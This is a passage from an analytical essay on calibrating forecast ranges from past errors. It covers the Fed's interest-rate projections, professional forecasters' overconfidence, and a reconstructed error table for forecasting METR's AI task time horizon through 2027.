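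If errors followed a bell curve, an outcome 2.3 RMSEs or more above the forecast would occur about one year in 100. A 70 percent range should miss three years in ten, so a single miss is weak evidence against it. The size of this miss is better evidence that the bell curve was wrong, or that the RMSE was too small for the conditions. The three rows all reflect the same surge in inflation, so they aren't three separate failures.

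When policymakers think the usual range is too narrow, the Fed adds a warning but doesn't widen the range. In December 2021 all 18 policymakers correctly said that inflation was harder to predict than it had been over the previous 20 years. But from late 2007 until Reifschneider and Tulip's paper, most policymakers had also called the outlook unusually uncertain in well over half of the releases.

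### Why the choice of years matters

The December 2021 range used errors from 2001 to 2020. Those years included two crises in which the Fed cut its rate to almost zero, but no surge in inflation like the one that followed. Forecast errors had been larger before the mid-1980s, so a window going back to the 1970s would probably have given a wider range, but that range would have been too wide for most of the years in between.

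A crisis widens the ranges only after it has happened. Suppose that the RMSE is 1.5 points, and that one ordinary year in the window is replaced by a year with a miss of 3.5. The new RMSE is

√((19 × 1.5² + 3.5²) / 20) ≈ 1.7

This makes the range a bit wider for the next 20 years, whether or not a similar shock is any more likely.

### Why ranges near zero are lopsided

For the end of 2022, the bottom of the range would have been 0.9 − 1.5, or −0.6 percent. The Fed has never set a target range below zero, so it cuts the published range off at zero and notes that the shortened range covers less than 70 percent of outcomes. On a bell curve, 0 to 2.4 percent covers only about 57 percent of outcomes. But if the Fed would never go below zero, the 27 percent chance of a negative rate becomes a chance that the rate stays at zero. The range then covers about 84 percent of outcomes, and the rest are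 all above it.

The deeper problem, which cutting off the bottom of the range doesn't fix, is that past errors were large mostly because rates fell much further than forecasters expected. In December 2021 the rate had almost no room to fall, so a big miss could only come from a rise, and the record contained few big misses of that kind.

### How well people judge their own uncertainty

The Survey of Professional Forecasters asks economists how likely growth and inflation are to fall within various ranges. Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024) compared their answers from 1982 to 2022 with what happened. For each forecast, it divided the squared error by the variance implied by the forecaster's probabilities. This ratio should average one if forecasters judge their uncertainty correctly.

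For forecasts between one and two years ahead, the ratio was between two and four, so the typical error was 1.4 to 2 times as large as the forecasters implied. On a bell curve, a range they thought had a 68 percent chance of containing the outcome would really have had a 38 to 52 percent chance. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the ratio was below one, so the forecasters were slightly too cautious. The long-range results are uncertain, especially for inflation, where the data are also consistent with no overconfidence.

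A follow-up post, Liberty Street Economics' *Can Professional Forecasters Predict Uncertain Times?* (2024), tested whether forecasters make larger errors when they say they are less certain. For forecasts up to about three quarters ahead, errors grew roughly in proportion to stated uncertainty. Beyond a year, stated uncertainty was unrelated to the size of errors in growth forecasts and only weakly related for inflation. When the pandemic began, forecasters' average uncertainty about the next year's growth doubled, but their uncertainty about inflation barely rose between 2020 and 2022.

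Neither post covers interest rates, but their results support using past errors to set the error ranges for long forecasts. Forecasters seem to know when the present is unusually uncertain, so their judgement is more useful for the next few months.

AI forecasters have a mixed record. Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, complained that many people have very confident opinions about AI's future and would have been equally confident five years earlier. But some forecasters' ranges have held up. According to Alexander, the only result outside the 90 percent ranges in the 2016 survey of machine learning researchers was that AI had not yet mastered the video game Angry Birds. The benchmark ranges in the 2025 survey analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* were also about right.

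Other ranges were much too narrow, including those in Steinhardt's first contest and the 2025 participants' ranges for revenue. If the 90 percent ranges in the 2022 survey of researchers had been accurate, one or two of the 32 milestones would have arrived before their ranges began. Eight did, a few of them before the survey itself.

The likely reason for the difference is that ranges hold when progress is close to the pace people expect and fail together when it isn't. A forecaster can't tell in advance which will happen. The forecast horizon doesn't explain the difference, since the good 2016 ranges were for years ahead, while those in Steinhardt's contest were for about one year ahead.

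### A range for the task time horizon

The Fed's method needs a record of past errors. Nobody forecast the task time horizon before 2025, but we can use METR's figures to reconstruct what a simple rule would have predicted. The rule assumes that the average pace of growth since GPT-2, which had a horizon of about 2 seconds in February 2019, continues for another year.

For example, the horizon grew from 2 seconds to about an hour in the 73 months to March 2025, which is 10.8 doublings, or 1.8 a year. Continuing at that rate gives a forecast of 3.4 hours for March 2026. The best measured horizon by then was about 12 hours, so the forecast was 1.8 doublings too low. The table shows forecasts that were too low as negative errors.

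| Forecast made in | Best horizon at the time | Forecast for a year later | Actual horizon a year later | Error (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 9 seconds | 19 seconds | 36 seconds | −1.0 |
| March 2022 | 36 seconds | 1.5 minutes | 4 minutes | −1.4 |
| March 2023 | 4 minutes | 13 minutes | 4 minutes | +1.7 |
| March 2024 | 4 minutes | 10 minutes | 1 hour | −2.5 |
| March 2025 | 1 hour | 3.4 hours | 12 hours | −1.8 |

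The RMSE is about 1.76 doublings, or a factor of 3.4. In November 2026 the longest horizon was 27 hours, and the average pace since GPT-2 was 2.0 doublings a year. The rule therefore forecasts about 109 hours for November 2027. Dividing and multiplying by 3.4 gives a range of roughly 32 to 370 hours, or from four working days to a little over two working months.

The range is symmetric in doublings but lopsided in hours, which suits a quantity that can't fall below zero. It also includes the forecast of about 270 hours, which assumes the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the recent pace that Kinniment and colleagues estimated.

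As a test, suppose the same rule had been applied in November 2025, when the best horizon was 5.3 hours. It would have forecast 21 hours for November 2026, with a range of about 6 to 70 hours based only on the errors known at the time. The actual horizon was 27 hours, which is within that range.

### What is wrong with the AI range

With only five errors, even if they were independent and followed a bell curve, the true typical error could be anywhere from 1.1 to 4.3 doublings (a 95 percent confidence interval), which is a factor of 2 to 20. The errors aren't fully independent, because the 4-minute figure for March 2024 affects two rows. If that figure is too low, one forecast looks too high and the next one too low.

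The figures also depend on which tasks METR uses. On its original set, the best horizon was 5 minutes in March 2023 and 9 minutes in March 2024, rather than 4 minutes on both dates. With those figures, the RMSE falls from 1.8 to 1.4 doublings. The 27-hour figure comes from another set, and METR may have changed the tasks again by late 2027.

METR's time horizon estimates can change even without new tasks. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that fixing a mistake in the statistical model lowered recent horizons by up to 20 percent, about a third of a doubling. METR's 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, is about as wide as the whole forecast range. So part of what the table counts as forecast error may be measurement error.

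Four of the five forecasts were also too low, and the average error was about one doubling. We could correct for this by doubling the forecast to about 217 hours, with a range of 80 to 590. But the same correction would have raised the November 2025 forecast from 21 hours to 41, which is further from the actual 27. Correcting CBO's forecasts for their old bias would likewise have made the 2026 forecast worse.

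Future forecasts may not miss in the same direction. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, argued that the pace would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once trial-and-error training used a large share of computing power. But Newsroom America reported that a November METR study found that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. If that continues, forecasts based on the past pace will be too low again.

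The largest difference from the Fed's method is that nobody made the forecasts in the AI table. The Fed uses the errors of people who were trying to predict interest rates, while the AI table shows how a rule chosen in 2026 would have done. We already know that the horizon grew exponentially, so an exponential rule is an obvious choice, but someone in 2021 might have picked a worse one. A person following AI closely in 2024, however, might have expected reasoning models and beaten the rule.

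### Past errors or unaided judgement

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast a median horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 60 percent chance that it would be between about 15 and 40 hours. A 60 percent range based on the rule's past errors would have been roughly 7 to 57 hours, about twice as wide in doublings. Both ranges contain the November figure of 27 hours, so Cotra's narrower one was more useful. But Cotra's later guess of more than 100 hours was far outside the January range. Either that range was too narrow to reflect what Cotra believed or the revision was an overreaction, and one forecast isn't enough to tell which.

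For a quantity with several years of measurements, past errors are probably still a better starting point than judgement alone, at least for the width of the range. The AI range is crude, but forecasters' own ranges have varied from well calibrated to far too narrow. Forecasters can then use judgement to move the range or change its width, as long as they say why. A forecaster who knows that a company is about to release a much better model should use that information.

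The method gets worse at longer horizons, where people's own ranges are also least reliable. Two years ahead, the same rule has an RMSE of 2.7 doublings, or a factor of nearly 7. That figure comes from four overlapping forecasts, all too low, and the one made in March 2024 missed by 4.8 doublings. For an event that happens only once, like the arrival of the first Automated Coder, there are no past errors. A forecaster could use errors from forecasts of other technologies, but would then have to judge which technologies are similar enough.
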